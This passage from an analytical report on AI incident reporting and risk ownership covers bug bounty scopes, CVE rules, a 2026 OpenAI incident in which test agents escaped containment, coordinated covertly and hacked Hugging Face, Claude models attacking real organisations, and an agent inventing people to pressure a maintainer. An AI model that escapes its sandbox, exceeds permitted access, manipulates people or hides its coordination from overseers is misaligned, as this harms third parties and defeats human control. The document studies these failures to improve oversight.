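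At Microsoft, the report fits neither half of the classification. The security half rates prompt injections and similar flaws by what they allow an attacker to do. The other half mainly concerns generated content, such as election falsehoods and hate speech. Only its fairness category explicitly mentions a system's behaviour as well as its content, but deleting everyone's records is not unequal treatment. For a separate Copilot bounty, Microsoft asks the reporter to describe the "attack vector", and this case has none. Staff could still take up the case, since Microsoft says its lists are incomplete and welcomes reports of societal harm.

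OpenAI's safety programme comes closest to covering harm that an agent causes without an attacker. It accepts reports that one of OpenAI's agents "performs some potentially harmful action not listed above", provided that the harm is plausible and material. This clause doesn't require an attacker, and the rule that an attack must work half the time applies only to prompt injections. But OpenAI presents the programme as a defence against misuse and abuse, so its staff might read the clause narrowly. The clause also covers only OpenAI's own products, so a customer who had built an agent on an OpenAI model might not qualify.

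Whether Anthropic counts an agent's deletion of a company's database as a vulnerability could depend on the agent's permissions. Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking first. If other software then runs those files, Anthropic holds the user who turned on the mode responsible and does not count the result as a vulnerability. Its staff might reason the same way about a database that the agent had permission to delete. If the agent had bypassed the permission prompt, the company that lost the database could report a code flaw to Anthropic. Otherwise, it could write to Anthropic's address for safety issues.

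Anthropic's new severity scale would not help rate misaligned agent behaviour, because it starts with what an attacker gains. If an agent deletes a database unprompted, no attacker gains anything, so the scoring would stop at 0 without accounting for the lost records. That is reasonable for a scale designed for jailbreaks, but a company would have to devise a different one for misaligned behaviour.

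### Flaws in models and the CVE register

A company can also learn of flaws from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, the public register of software vulnerabilities. Each entry gets a unique number, so that users of the affected software can tell whether they are talking about the same flaw. The organisations that assign the numbers are often the software's suppliers.

The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* define a vulnerability partly as a weakness that "can be exploited, causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". Under the rules, suppliers may not refuse to assign a CVE number solely because the product uses AI. The leaked file has a clear precedent in CVE-2024-3303, which is listed by CIRCL, a Luxembourg computer security centre. This flaw in the software development platform GitLab let an attacker use prompt injection to read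 a private issue (an entry in a project's list of tasks and bugs). CIRCL's entry listed the affected and safe versions, so GitLab's customers could act on it.

A jailbreak would rarely qualify as a vulnerability. It usually lacks the security impact the rules require. Under the rules, bypassing an inherently imperfect detection technique, such as a filter for harmful requests, also should not be treated as a vulnerability.

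The deleted database could count as a security case under the CVE Program's rules. The program's examples of a security impact include a decrease in a target's availability, and its definition of a vulnerability covers behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy. A supplier might therefore decide that an agent product without a confirmation step for deletions has a vulnerability, and others who assign CVE numbers should normally accept that decision. But if the customer had switched off a well-documented confirmation step, the rules would treat the change as the customer's choice. The rules also advise against assigning numbers to products that were never publicly available, which would exclude an agent that a company had built for itself.

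The supplier usually decides first whether a flaw gets a CVE number, even though an entry may embarrass it. If the flaw is already public and the supplier declines to assign a number or does not answer within 72 hours, a body higher up in the CVE Program must decide. This check is useful, and reports made through a feedback button do not get it.

Researchers and vendors also disagree about whether a model itself, as opposed to the software around it, can have a vulnerability. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that it almost never can. It compares the model to a database that receives an attacker's raw queries through an application. The database answers them as designed, so the flaw is in the application. Similarly, a model that responds badly to a malicious prompt is doing ordinary inference, and the application should have controlled who could send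 prompts and what they could contain. NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberate poisoning of training data, because it can leave a reproducible backdoor in a specific set of weights.

This argument works well for the leaked file but less well for the deletion, because a database only runs the queries it receives, whereas the model generated the destructive command itself. NVIDIA also objects that an entry is useless if it describes a weakness common to all models. That is a better reason for caution, though it would not apply if one model deleted databases much more often than its competitors. NVIDIA must handle reports about its own products, so a narrow scope would also save it work.

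The people who run the register lean towards NVIDIA's view. According to minutes from the CVE Board (2025), a working group was drafting guidance on AI products that October, and its members thought most problems arose in applications rather than in models. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to sort about 128,000 register entries from 2021 to 2025 and found that roughly 1.57% were relevant to AI. About two thirds of those were conventional flaws in the software used to build or run AI. The rest, some 670 entries, involved attacks on AI itself. Maugeri had no category for AI that fails without an attacker, so the study cannot show whether the register contains any such cases.

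### Why companies keep the scope narrow

Companies have practical reasons for keeping model behaviour out of their bounty programmes. A security engineer can normally reproduce a flaw in code, fix it and confirm that it has gone. An agent may behave differently each time, as the Princeton researchers found. If it deletes the database in one run out of 20, an engineer would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. Each run would also need a fresh copy of the database and the same instructions.

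An engineer who reproduces the behaviour may still have nothing to patch. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that Google's AI safety teams need the user's context and the model version to diagnose a problem, and then deal with it through long-term training of the whole model. They prefer the feedback button because it records those details automatically. Needing the details is not a good reason to exclude the report from the security process. At its 2026 event, Microsoft asked researchers both to press the "thumbs down" button under Copilot's answer and to file a security report with the conversation's identification number, which gave its staff the technical record and a case to follow up.

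OpenAI's 50% standard for prompt injection similarly shows that a programme can handle behaviour that varies between runs. A reporter who gets the attack to work in 12 attempts out of 20 has met it. The same standard would be far too strict for reports of an agent deleting a database, since an agent that destroyed its customer's data in one run out of 20 would be unusable. Programmes need a lower threshold for more serious harm, and more test runs to show whether a failure meets it.

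Staff time is another constraint. At a July forum on vulnerabilities discovered with AI, held by the CVE Program (2026), participants described a sharp rise in reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms. Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA said that at higher volumes it can be hard even to find the right product or engineering team for a report. The participants were discussing ordinary software flaws. A company that also paid for every report of a bad chatbot answer could expect far more reports, since almost anyone can get a chatbot to give one.

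*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI (2024)* argues for a disclosure process that covers flaws in AI as well as security vulnerabilities. It builds on the established practice of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a finder tells the supplier first and the two agree when to publish. The paper accepts the companies' point that AI is different. A flaw in a model has to meet a statistical threshold, because a single bad output proves little, and many important complaints, such as those about bias, are not security vulnerabilities under the CVE definition. Companies have mostly cited these differences as reasons to keep such complaints out of the process, but the paper argues for adapting the process to include them.

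Anthropic's response to the Fable 5 jailbreaks supports the paper's argument. Jailbreaks had not become any easier to patch by July 2026, and Anthropic's draft lets staff raise the severity of those with no near-term remedy. But mishandling a report had become riskier for the developer, after one report led the government to restrict a product. A deleted database seriously harms the customer but barely affects the developer, so developers have had less reason to build a similar process for such incidents.

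Regulators can provide that reason. The paper notes that the US Food and Drug Administration requires medical device companies to run coordinated disclosure programmes for cybersecurity. A similar rule for AI flaws would give the company with the deleted database somewhere to send its report, but the developer's staff would still need the authority to have the model retrained.

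## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had told them to attack practice targets, not another company, so this was misaligned behaviour. Customers whose agents misbehave have to persuade the developer to take an interest, but OpenAI had no one to persuade because this happened in its own tests.

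OpenAI's technical report of 26 August comes closest to documenting a test of who is responsible for such behaviour inside a laboratory. Employees saw parts of the problem three times before the break-in, and each time the work soon continued.

### Eight weeks from first sighting to disclosure

OpenAI gives dates for what its staff saw and did.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
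|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging unauthorised messages, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged network scanning, which responders traced to a hacking test whose agents were messaging one another | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service | They opened a security incident, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
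| 6–7 July | OpenAI brought a rebuilt service online | Staff reported the flaw to the software's vendor and resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody noticed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests and, the next day, connected them with Hugging Face |
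| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | |

By 27 June OpenAI's responders had worked out that agents meant to be isolated were leaving messages for one another and using an internal service to get around the network. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response were still not aware of the messaging or its significance eight days later.

OpenAI responded quickly to the software flaw in July, and within about a day it had removed the agents' shared credential, blocked the vulnerable route and told the vendor. But it had not changed the agents, and by 8 July they were back on the internet through another flaw. The vendor was easy to identify, and security teams have a settled procedure for reporting flaws to vendors. OpenAI had no equally clear procedure for agents that kept looking for a way out.

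Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI remained unaware for about a week. After finding out, OpenAI had by 25 July stopped all training and use of the research model that led the attack, and of models derived from it. People at OpenAI clearly had the authority to stop the work, but they learned of the intrusion too late.

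### Security incident or misalignment?

OpenAI (2026) first announced its part in the breach under the heading "Security" and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". Five weeks later, the company also described the events as misaligned behaviour, and its technical report had separate chapters on the lessons for security and alignment. Both labels are accurate, because Hugging Face had suffered an intrusion, regardless of who or what carried it out, and OpenAI had a model that would attack other people's computers to pass a test.

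An essay in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, criticizes OpenAI for presenting the event in its July announcement as proof of how capable the models were, rather than as negligence or a badly configured test. The criticism is fair as to emphasis, although OpenAI did say in the announcement that it needed stronger containment and monitoring. In August, OpenAI also conceded that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

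In the technical report, OpenAI concludes that new kinds of agent behaviour "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". Recognising them may take specialists in alignment, safety, security and post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The company therefore promised a misalignment protocol with four parts:

1. Severity-based triggers will define which behaviours staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents.
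2. An escalation procedure will cover warnings from employees as well as from automated monitors.
3. Rules on response ownership will specify which teams must take part.
4. Decision rights will settle who can pause or end a run, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

Each part addresses a failure in the timeline. In late May, a trigger for unauthorised coordination would have required the team to report the messages, whatever it thought of them. On 5 July, a rule on response ownership could have brought in an alignment researcher, who might have asked why the agents wanted administrator control. Two days later, a named person would have had to approve the restart and might have hesitated.

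In August, however, the protocol was still being planned, and OpenAI had not publicly named the teams or the decision-makers. The company is adding the protocol to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which is separate from its cybersecurity plan. Yet the alerts of 27 June and 19 July both came from a cybersecurity tool. If the next alert does too, the security staff who receive it will have to recognise that the safety plan applies.

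OpenAI's explanation about categories also deserves some scepticism, because it makes the company look better than saying that staff saw the problem and let it continue. The events did fit the category of security, since a security tool raised the alarm, responders investigated, and OpenAI opened a formal security incident. Treating the events this way seems to have led responders to look for holes in the software, when they also needed to ask what the agents were trying to do.

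### Monitoring, isolation and judgement

The same report also supports explanations in which ownership matters less. One is that OpenAI already had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but used them mainly on internal coding and some training runs, and not on these evaluations. OpenAI believes its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

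That is plausible, though by then OpenAI had used hindsight to make the monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. Better monitoring would also have helped only if the person who received the alert had acted on it. On 27 June the responders received an alert, correctly identified the test behind it, and still advised that the run could continue.

Weak isolation best explains how the break-in was possible. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet but let them reach a shared internal service that contained undiscovered flaws. If the isolation had held, Hugging Face would have been safe no matter how badly OpenAI handled its warnings. But it does not explain why OpenAI left the problem unresolved for more than six weeks after employees first saw agents reach the internet.

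The events of 27 June look more like a misjudgement of severity. The responders had most of the relevant facts and drew the wrong conclusion. Their mistake is understandable, since a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious network activity, and an agent that exceeds its instructions can look much like one that is doing well. They may also have been overstretched. In a letter to OpenAI, 15 state attorneys general cited a Reuters report in which people familiar with the company's practices said employees sometimes struggled to keep up with data from several evaluations at once. A named risk owner with the same facts and workload might have made the same decision.

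The break-in therefore had more to do with isolation than with ownership. Ownership explains more of the delay, because the team that saw the messages in May had no clear rule about when to escalate them, and the people who could have kept the tests stopped in July did not know enough to do so.

### Who has checked OpenAI's account

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack for METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risk. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, but accepted free use of its models. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them went on to take part in the attack.

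The three researchers' remit covered the agents but not the employees, OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies or the earlier incidents in training, including the first warning signs in May. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the researchers say that, except where they note it, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. The public account of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

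METR has since argued that independent researchers should lead or review investigations into the worst cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has recorded 44 cases in which agents built by the big AI companies escaped from tests, faked their results or did something their users did not want.

### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

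OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, and the earliest dated from April.

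The models were working in test environments run by Irregular, the security-testing firm. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, they did, and neither company knew. OpenAI has reported that its models also reached the public internet through a misconfigured Irregular test.

In this case the gap in ownership was between two organisations. Anthropic wrote the instructions and Irregular supplied the environment, and either could have checked the connection or read the logs more carefully. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a good rule for a shared risk, because if both sides follow it, neither waits for the other.

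Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, after finding the first suspicious records. Four days later it notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic responded much faster than OpenAI, but it knew what to look for from OpenAI's example, and it had missed its own first cases for about three months.

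In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks.) The company argued that the models had good reason to think they were in a simulation because it had told them they were.

Anthropic's own evidence complicates that argument. In all four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and kept attacking. In another test, a newer research model also recognised that its target was real, but it stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison. Still, differences between the models may partly explain why one stopped and the other did not.

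A month later, Anthropic had changed its classification. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The August classification gives Anthropic's alignment researchers problems to fix as well, whereas under the July one, better containment might have looked like most of the solution.

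Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, so a shortage of security effort does not explain what it missed. It later concluded that the wider security programme had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It also found that human reviewers had dismissed some valid warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, much as OpenAI's on-call staff had let the June run continue.

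Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that an environment is sealed and that its tasks are solvable, because agents facing an impossible task are more likely to exceed their permitted limits. It also wants limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," which still apply if someone leaves a connection open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false. In Khlaaf's terms, the instruction is a safety requirement.

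### How the UK institute stopped its tests within an hour

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that week. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers from a research system on 28 July. Staff running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, and the institute declared a security incident. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

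The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the most that the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented several people to press a project's human maintainer into accepting its code, but the maintainer refused.

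That rate is far higher than Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic searched a large and varied set of evaluations for break-ins at real organisations. The institute counted any unsanctioned action in a single difficult challenge with open internet access, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to complete within the rules.

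Clear ownership probably helped the institute respond quickly. It cannot stop a developer from releasing a model, but it owned this evaluation, and the people investigating could shut the evaluation down. They declared a security incident without first settling whether the behaviour was a security or an alignment matter, and the institute is now analysing it as both. But the warning was also harder to dismiss than OpenAI's had been in June, because the agent had approached strangers on a public website. OpenAI had also announced its own breach just a week before.

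The institute did less well at detection. The behaviour began on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed, and staff caught it through general security monitoring because nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. A risk owner's job includes checking whether the risks they have accepted are still acceptable.

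### What officials called the events

Officials outside the companies mostly described the events in terms that matched their own powers. The OECD's incident monitor, which has no such powers, contradicted itself. Its automated system distinguishes an AI incident, in which harm has occurred, from an AI hazard, in which harm is only plausible.

The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) classes Anthropic's cases as an incident. But the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* classes the OpenAI events as a hazard on the ground that no direct harm had occurred, although its own summary mentions breaches at Hugging Face and elsewhere. A third OECD entry, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny*, covers both companies and also uses "hazard".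 The OECD's system classifies events from news coverage, and it justifies the third entry's label by citing an article about warnings of future catastrophe. A researcher who used these labels to count real harm could include Anthropic's smaller breaches and leave out the attack on Hugging Face.

The 15 state attorneys general treated the incident as a case of a dangerous product. In their letter of 3 August, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, among others. They asked it to stop evaluations of this kind until it showed that it could run them in a controlled way. Stopping would prevent a repeat, but OpenAI would release its next model knowing less about what it could do.

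Their demand that OpenAI preserve records may prove more useful. It covers any concerns, complaints or recommendations about safeguards in testing, along with material on the employees who were involved or aware. These records could show what happened to the warning in May, which the company's public account does not explain. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena three weeks later.

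The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing and wanted to know why it had not identified the activity sooner. *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026) calls the event a security incident in its title.

A week later, 29 lawmakers wrote to OpenAI, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). In their letter, released by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), they also used the term "security incident", but they raised possible negligence and called for hearings and federal guardrails. In a separate letter from Casar's office, House Democrats told Anthropic that its cases were "no ordinary cybersecurity incidents" and might have serious implications for national security.

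OpenAI replied on 31 August, and Casar (2026) called the answer insufficient. He complained that OpenAI had let evaluations continue after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. The complaint is slightly unfair about the second alert, since OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations only on 7 July, after repairs. Casar also asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, "at what level, on what date, by whom". This comes closer than the other officials' questions to asking who owned the risk, because OpenAI cannot answer it fully without naming someone.

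### Whether the EU's AI Act covers a test that escapes

The European Commission's concern was compliance with the AI Act. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, and that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. To answer them, a laboratory would probably need its security, safety and research teams to work together.

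Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these tests. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that a company carries out before it places a model on the market or puts it into service. If that exemption covers a laboratory's internal tests, the Commission may have no power over what OpenAI did in June and July.

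The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that OpenAI's test became real-world testing when the agents reached another company's live systems. OpenAI could reply that in the Act this term refers to deliberate trials, in which a company gathers data on a system's intended use, and that nobody planned this break-in.

The Commission's case looks stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the research model that led the attack. OpenAI never intended to release the research model. It sells GPT-5.6 to customers, and in its July announcement it described only the research model as "pre-release", so it would have more difficulty presenting a test of GPT-5.6 Sol as pre-release research.

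*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers and could open formal investigations that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. If the Commission loses the argument over the exemption, a developer could keep a dangerous model in the laboratory indefinitely without having to tell the AI Office what it does there. Laws against computer intrusion would still apply but would not require anyone to act on a warning like the one in May.

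## Who owns AI risk in companies that use AI

Most companies that run AI agents did not train the underlying model and, unlike AI laboratories, have no alignment team. When one of their agents misbehaves, the problem goes to someone whose main job is something else. In *Why AI Agents Demand a New Workforce Model*, Kale (2026) describes a year of attending design reviews for AI systems about to go live. A team would demonstrate an agent that could investigate a security alert and recommend how to contain the threat. Someone would then ask who would own the decision when the agent acted, and everyone would fall silent.

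### Six candidates

At least six people in an ordinary company could plausibly have answered. Titles and powers vary, but the roles usually differ along these lines.

| Role | Risks the person can usually see | Decisions the person can usually make |
|---|---|---|
| CISO | Attacks, leaks, agents with too much access | Set security rules; cut off an agent's access |
| Chief AI officer | Which AI projects exist and whether they work | Fund and approve projects; set AI policy |
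| Chief risk officer | How AI compares with the company's other risks | Recommend how much risk to accept |
| Head of privacy or legal | Misuse of personal data; breaches of law or contract | Hold up a project or purchase on legal grounds |
| Responsible AI lead | Unfair or unexplained decisions about people | Review proposed uses; sometimes refuse them |
| Head of the unit using the agent | What the agent is for and what results it gets | Write its instructions, set its budget, stop using it |

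The Five Eyes agencies' advice to use existing cybersecurity frameworks favours the CISO as the owner of AI risk. The consultancy BCG, in *Cybersecurity at AI Speed Requires Synchronization*, recommends that the CISO set the overall framework, technology teams do much of the work, such as patching, and business teams operate within guardrails. This lets the CISO enforce the rules without running every system, but only for agents the CISO knows about. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, warns security leaders that an employee has probably already connected an agent to something without telling them, and that refusing requests encourages more of this. Clinton is deputy CISO at Anthropic, which sells agents and so has an interest in security leaders approving them. The warning is still sound, because security leaders can't manage the risk from agents they don't know about.

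The chief AI officer is the newest candidate to own AI risk. *Briefing · June 28, 2026* (2026) cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which 76% said their company had one, up from 26% in 2025. The rise is so steep that many companies may have given the title to someone who already had another job. A chief AI officer knows which agents the company has, but also has a reason to want them to succeed.

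A chief risk officer is more independent but usually works further from the agent, and may learn about it from a quarterly report. Privacy staff often work closer to it. Entrekin explains in *Who Should Own AI Risk at Your Organization?* that they already assess software vendors and know what data goes where, so many companies make them responsible for AI risk too. They would have had little reason to question the uptime agent, because it changed a server's settings and touched no personal data.

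Entrekin, deputy CISO at the bug bounty company HackerOne, thinks the most senior security leader should own AI security risks. Safety risks are harder to assign because product, legal, privacy, public relations and marketing all have a claim to them, and Entrekin argues that if they all own a risk together, nobody owns it. Entrekin's examples of safety risks are all things a chatbot might do in conversation: say something inappropriate, teach someone to cause harm, or impersonate a person. Neither these nor the security examples include an agent that does harm by changing a setting, with no attacker involved.

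Entrekin proposes a council of department heads, led by the data protection officer or another senior privacy official. A council is a good place to decide which uses of AI to allow, but Entrekin's objection to joint ownership applies to it too: "good luck getting all of these leaders together for quick decisions". So someone needs the power to stop an agent without waiting for the next meeting.

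A responsible AI lead may have approved the uptime agent, but that doesn't mean anyone tested what it would do to avoid a restart. In TechTarget's *The AI market does not understand AI safety*, Stuart Battersby of Chatterbox Labs, which sells safety testing, explains that responsible AI products often manage policies and record who signed off a project, whereas safety testing examines how the system responds.

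The two kinds of work can be combined. At BCG, a chief AI ethics officer and a council of senior executives oversee high-risk projects, according to IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025). Specialists in engineering, security, data protection and law record the risks and the necessary safeguards in a shared tool, which the project's executive sponsor can check at any time. This gives the sponsor much of the information an owner needs, at least about risks that somebody anticipated.

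### What the surveys asked

Survey results on who owns AI risk differ, partly because the surveys cover different questions. ISACA (2026), a professional association for people in IT audit, security and related fields, asked about it most directly. It asked more than 3,400 people in these fields who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error in their organisation. Only 28% chose the most common answer, the board or executives, and 20% did not know.

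The answers varied by region. ISACA found in February 2026 that 38% of the poll's 681 European respondents named the board or an executive. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* reports that half of the respondents in Oceania did. The difference could reflect company law or who chose to take part.

In the spring of 2024, IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and asked which function had primary responsibility for AI *governance*. Privacy and legal teams tied as the most common answer.

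The consultancy Pearl Meyer asked 108 board members and executives about AI *strategy*. According to *Briefing · June 28, 2026*, 90% of boards said the company's top executives owned it, but only 32% of those executives agreed they were accountable as a group. The others named heads of functions, business leaders or people a level further down.

| Survey | Question, in brief | Main answers |
|---|---|---|
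| ISACA, published March 2026 | Who is ultimately responsible if AI causes harm? | Board or executives 28%; don't know 20%; chief information or technology officer 18%; CISO 13% |
| IAPP, spring 2024 | Which function has primary responsibility for AI governance? | Privacy 22%; legal and compliance 22%; IT 17%; data governance 10%; ethics 6% |
| Pearl Meyer, relayed in June 2026 | Who owns AI strategy? | Top executives: 90% of boards, 32% of the executives themselves |

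These results conflict less than they appear to, because ISACA asked who answers for harm after it happens and IAPP asked who does the work beforehand. A company's privacy team could run its AI reviews while its board remained answerable for the outcome. Neither question covers who can stop an agent.

The choice of respondents also affects the results. Ashley Casovan, who runs IAPP's AI Governance Center, admits in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias". (The same article gives privacy teams' share of primary responsibility as 67%, which conflicts with the 22% in IAPP's own report.) ISACA's sample included many people who work in cybersecurity, yet only 13% named the CISO. Both associations sell AI training or credentials, and IAPP wrote its report with Credo AI, which sells governance software.

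Someone who answered "don't know" in ISACA's poll may work at a company that has a risk owner but never told them who it is. But when an agent misbehaves, an auditor or security analyst who doesn't know whom to call is in much the same position as one whose company has no risk owner.

The poll's results on decision rights are more worrying. More than half of respondents (56%) did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, while 32% thought they could do it within an hour. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), which gives the full results, found that 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI when things go wrong. Companies rehearse security incidents more than any other emergency, so people are unlikely to be better prepared for an agent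 that causes harm while its account and permissions look normal.

Human approval would catch some of those cases, but only 36% of ISACA's respondents said people approve most AI-generated actions in advance. Another 26% said people review selected decisions or patterns afterwards, and 11% said people intervene only when alerted.

The IAPP survey predates the spread of agents, but it helps explain why responsibility is unclear. Asked about the difficulties of reporting on AI governance, 44% of respondents mentioned the lack of a clear mandate. Only 18% thought their AI governance budget was sufficient, and 64% thought it was not. Even so, more than half of respondents expected extra duties for each of the privacy, legal, security and IT functions, according to IAPP's accompanying infographic (2025).

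Companies with newer programmes tended to put a top executive in charge of AI governance, while those with more mature ones tended to choose a vice president or senior manager. A senior manager probably has more time for the job, but may have less power to overrule the head of a profitable business unit.

*New Report* (2026), by the compliance auditor Schellman, describes the opposite problem. It found that companies often expect one leader to own AI governance, approve AI projects and take the consequences, although they divide responsibility for financial controls or data privacy among several departments. Both descriptions could be true of the same company if four teams review an agent and one executive signs the form. Schellman recommends spreading accountability, which makes sense for the reviews, since no executive can check the security, legal and technical details alone. It makes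 less sense for the power to stop an agent, which is easier to use when one person clearly has it.

### What happened to people who owned ethics

Companies have previously assigned risks to specialists who had little power. For "Owning Ethics" (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed Silicon Valley employees responsible for ethical problems, whom they called "ethics owners". They had to work within an industry that put its faith in talent, technical solutions and the market. It was easier for them to get a checklist or a new tool adopted than to persuade the company not to build something profitable.

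Bogdana Rakova and colleagues found similar limits in "Where Responsible AI Meets Reality" (2021), based on 26 interviews with practitioners from 19 organisations. Their interviewees commonly described a lack of accountability, badly aligned incentives and companies that acted only under outside pressure. Some responsible AI work depended on people volunteering on top of their normal jobs.

A later interview study, "Walking the Walk of AI Ethics" (2023) by Sanna Ali and colleagues, identified three obstacles to bringing ethics into product development. Launch dates took priority, ethical improvements were hard to express in the metrics companies reward, and frequent reorganisations broke up working relationships. Employees who raised concerns therefore took a personal risk.

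These studies mostly concern technology companies that build AI, and they all predate the current generation of agents. A factory or hospital that buys an agent may behave differently. But the company with the unpatched server had a similar problem with metrics, because its weekly report included uptime but not the missing updates. A responsible AI lead who wanted to restrict the agent would have had to argue against an uptime figure that everybody liked.

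### Advice from Singapore and Australia

Singapore's government has published some of the most detailed advice on dividing these responsibilities. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the first version of the framework in January, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains.

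IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives an illustration that divides the work among four groups:

- **Leaders**, from board members to heads of department, set the goals, the permitted uses and the process for escalating problems.
- **Product teams** design, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it.
- **Cybersecurity teams** set basic protections and look for weaknesses.
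- **Users** follow the rules and promptly report anything that goes wrong.

This is a sensible division for a company that builds its own agents. A department that buys an agent may have no product team to monitor it, and could easily assume the vendor is doing so. No group in the illustration has explicit power to stop an agent, although IMDA tells companies to design procedures for taking malfunctioning agents offline.

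A case study in the same document fills part of the gap by describing how PwC Singapore divides responsibility for agents that draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use and human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls, an in-house development team builds the guardrails and monitors the models for changes, and subject specialists approve the text. The division is clear, but drafting is an easy case because a bad draft has no effect until a person uses it.

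IMDA recommends giving every agent its own identity, tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A human user is the best of these options, because an employee who traces a misbehaving agent to "Operations", or to another agent, still has to find out whom to call.

*Governance in the age of agentic AI*, a 2026 white paper from the Governance Institute of Australia, suggests naming an accountable owner for each agent, though it also allows companies to split the job among specialists. It advises boards and executives to approve a written statement of each agent's authority, covering the decisions it may make, its financial limits, what it must escalate and what only a person may decide. In the server case, writing such a statement would have forced someone to consider whether the agent should have authority over security settings.

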